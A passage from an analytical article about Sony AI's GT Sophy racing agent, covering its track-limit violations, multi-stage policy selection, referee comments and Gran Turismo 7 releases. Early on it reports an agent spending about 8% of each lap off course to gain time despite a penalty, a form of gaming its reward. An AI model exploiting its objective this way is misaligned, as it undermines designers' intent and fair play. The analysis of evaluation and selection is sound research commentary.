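| The same, after updating the car model | 122.93 s | 4.4 | About 2,100 |
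| Newly trained agent | 130.00 s | 0.9 | Over 80,000 |

GT Sophy makes a decision every tenth of a second. If a step is that long, the unchanged agent spent about 9.3 seconds of each lap off course, or 8% of the lap. This is surprising because its reward penalised leaving the course, and it seems to conflict with the ablation on Maggiore, in which agents trained with that penalty stayed within the limits on 98% of laps.

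The two studies may have defined the track limits differently. The Maggiore figure uses the game's own rulings, and a stricter boundary would count some legal lines over the kerbs as off course. But *Residual-MPPI* mentions driving on grass, so kerbs are unlikely to explain the whole difference. It warns that real grass would be dangerous but doesn't report how many of the 93 steps the game would have penalised.

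Staying on course added about 5.2 seconds to the lap. Some of that is probably time GT Sophy had gained by leaving the road. The rest may come from the planner, since updating its model of the car made the laps faster and cleaner. The remaining violations were minor, with the car just touching the boundary.

### From thousands of policies to one

GT Sophy's skills kept fluctuating after its average performance stopped improving, so a later version might be better at passing on a straight but worse in a chicane. The researchers told the referees that the last policy was usually not the best, and the agents that raced against people were not simply the last versions from training.

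The fluctuation arose because the agent trained on random samples from a large store of recent driving. If a batch contained few starts or chicanes, the agent could lose some of its skill at them. To reduce this risk, Wurman and colleagues kept the experience from each practice scenario in a separate store and drew a fixed share from each. In a test without the slipstream practice, agents with separate stores averaged 18.57 team points, while those with a single store averaged 16.73.

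This reduced the problem but didn't remove it, so the researchers saved policies at regular intervals and chose among thousands of them in five stages.

| Stage | Test | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| First filter | One race against other agents | Lap time, set against collisions and time off course |
| Skill tests | A fixed series that included fast laps, starts and slipstreaming | Combined scores in a ranked spreadsheet |
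| Committee | Review of the rankings, charts and videos | Which policies looked most competitive and best behaved |
| Tournament | Several races between each pair of remaining policies | Team points and collision measures, reviewed by the committee |
| Test drivers | Short races at Polyphony Digital | The drivers' opinions |

The first filter kept the policies on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other policy beats on one measure without being worse on another. For example, if one policy laps in 115.0 seconds with two collisions and another laps in 114.8 seconds with six, the filter keeps both. It drops a third policy that laps in 115.1 seconds with three collisions, because the first is faster and has fewer collisions.

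This filter removes policies that are dirty without being fast, but it always keeps the fastest policy, however many collisions it has. So the committee and the test drivers had to decide how much speed to give up for cleaner racing.

Repeated testing was also necessary because one race involves a lot of luck. Suppose 1,000 saved policies average 10 contacts per race, their true averages vary with a standard deviation of 1, and luck in a single race adds variation of the same size. The policy with the fewest contacts in the first test would have about 5.4, but would average about 7.7 in later races, so the real improvement would be only half as large as it first appeared. Testing the best candidates again helps show which ones are actually cleaner.

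### Was it the reward or the selection?

The ablations of the collision and off-course penalties showed that the reward mattered. The hurried retraining before the July event also suggests this. The researchers retrained instead of looking for politer policies among those they had already saved, which suggests that they didn't expect to find good enough ones there.

Choosing carefully among the saved policies can make a large difference without changing the reward, though the choice is limited to what training produces. In a hypothetical case where half of the saved policies push opponents wide in the first chicane, picking one at random would give an even chance of a penalty, while picking with a good test would avoid most of that risk.

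The practice scenarios also contributed. At Sarthe, whenever the agent lost control of the car during an evaluation, the program saved the situation from shortly before and used it as a starting point for further training. The agent repeatedly practiced avoiding its worst mistakes this way, without any change to the reward.

No published experiment separates these effects. A simple test would be to race several randomly chosen policies from the October training runs against the selected policy and compare their penalties. Without that test, the October results show how well the whole process worked, but they don't show how well the reward alone would have controlled the agent.

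### The referees on human guidance

One of *Nature*'s referees made a similar point in 2021, in the first report in the peer review file. The referee objected that human expertise seemed to be everywhere: in the agent's inputs, its multi-part reward, its practice courses and opponents, and the final choice of policy. The referee thought this fitted badly with the idea of an agent that learns only by interacting with its environment, and that the result would have been more impressive if the same setup had worked on another task.

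The researchers agreed that they had relied on human judgement and argued that the task required it, because sportsmanship has no precise definition and the agent had to race against people, who drive differently from its training opponents. One lesson they drew from the project was that "human involvement will be required" for AI systems that work closely with people and must respect social norms.

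A second referee called the first draft misleading because it gave the impression that training had converged and that the researchers had used the last policy. The referee considered the process for selecting a policy crucial to the system's success and wanted it described in the main text. The researchers clarified the wording but left the full description in the methods section for lack of space.

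The same referee suggested cutting the paragraphs on racing etiquette, since etiquette seemed to mean only that certain collisions weren't allowed. The researchers replied that whether a collision is allowed depends on context.

Their argument is convincing for contact between cars, where even stewards rely on judgement, but it doesn't explain why track limits also required human work. The game automatically detects whether a car is off course, so nobody has to interpret a social norm. The designers still had to choose the penalty's formula, set its weight for each track and check the resulting policies, because the rule doesn't determine how much reward the agent should lose for breaking it.

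One project also cannot show that human involvement "will be required". Ma and colleagues' later experiment gives the claim some support, since seven of the ten agents they produced without human feedback broke the limits. But the other three did not, so human feedback made agents more likely to stay within the limits but was not necessary.

In their published comments, the referees said little about track limits and did not ask how often GT Sophy exceeded them in a race. In the second round, the first referee no longer pressed the objection about human guidance, and the second referee recommended publication.

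### GT Sophy in Gran Turismo 7

*Race Together* lists two exhibition events in 2022, in Salzburg and Monaco, where GT Sophy raced against top players in rally cars, futuristic concept cars and ordinary racing cars. It gives no finishing order or penalties for either event. GT Sophy later appeared in a commercial game.

| Date | Release | What players could do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First version in Gran Turismo 7 | Race GT Sophy on four circuits |
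| November 2023 | GT Sophy 2.0 | Race it at any time, with over 340 cars on nine tracks |
| March 2025 | GT Sophy 2.1 | Set up custom races with over 500 cars and 19 track options |
| December 2025 | GT Sophy 3.0, in a paid add-on | Enter 50 new races, some with practice and qualifying, and 24-hour events |

In 2021, the researchers wanted their agent to beat four of the world's best players. By 2025, according to Sony AI, the aim was an achievable and enjoyable race for both beginners and experts. An agent that doesn't have to beat a champion can give up some lap time to leave more room at the track edge and beside other cars, but Sony AI doesn't say whether its agent did this.

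One agent also had to handle many more cars. The researchers used SHAP, which estimates how much each input affects a network's output, to find which facts about a car mattered most. The drivetrain was among the most important, while the car's weight was a poor predictor of how it would behave in a race. GT Sophy performed better when the network processed the fixed facts about a car separately from the changing race situation.

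GT Sophy 2.0 had to handle about 27,500 combinations of 340 cars, nine tracks and the nine dry tyre compounds it can use. That was far more than a committee could watch, which made the 2021 selection process impractical. Sony AI ran automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations at once. A program can count contacts and time off course, but these counts are only a rough guide to sportsmanship.

The researchers told Gerdes that, with tyre wear and fuel consumption off in 2021, GT Sophy lost nothing by attempting an unpromising pass on the outside. Since version 2.1, players have been able to set both rates. With tyre wear on, a car that slides through a failed pass or across the grass may be slower for several laps. That gives a driver a reason for restraint, but an agent with a ten-second horizon would hardly take the lost time into account unless its designers lengthened the horizon or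 added a penalty.

Sony AI says it trained version 2.1 to show more sportsmanship, finesse and temperament, and worked with Polyphony Digital to balance these qualities. It doesn't say which rewards it changed, how it measured the result, or whether it trained the released agent under the one-tyre limit used in Ma and colleagues' comparison.

Polyphony Digital describes version 3.0 as its most authentic AI racing so far. Sony AI's history of the project repeats that description but gives no figures for corner-cutting, wall contact or collisions by any released version. Because this is a company's account of its own product, it isn't enough to establish whether the released agent drives more cleanly than the one that raced in 2021.
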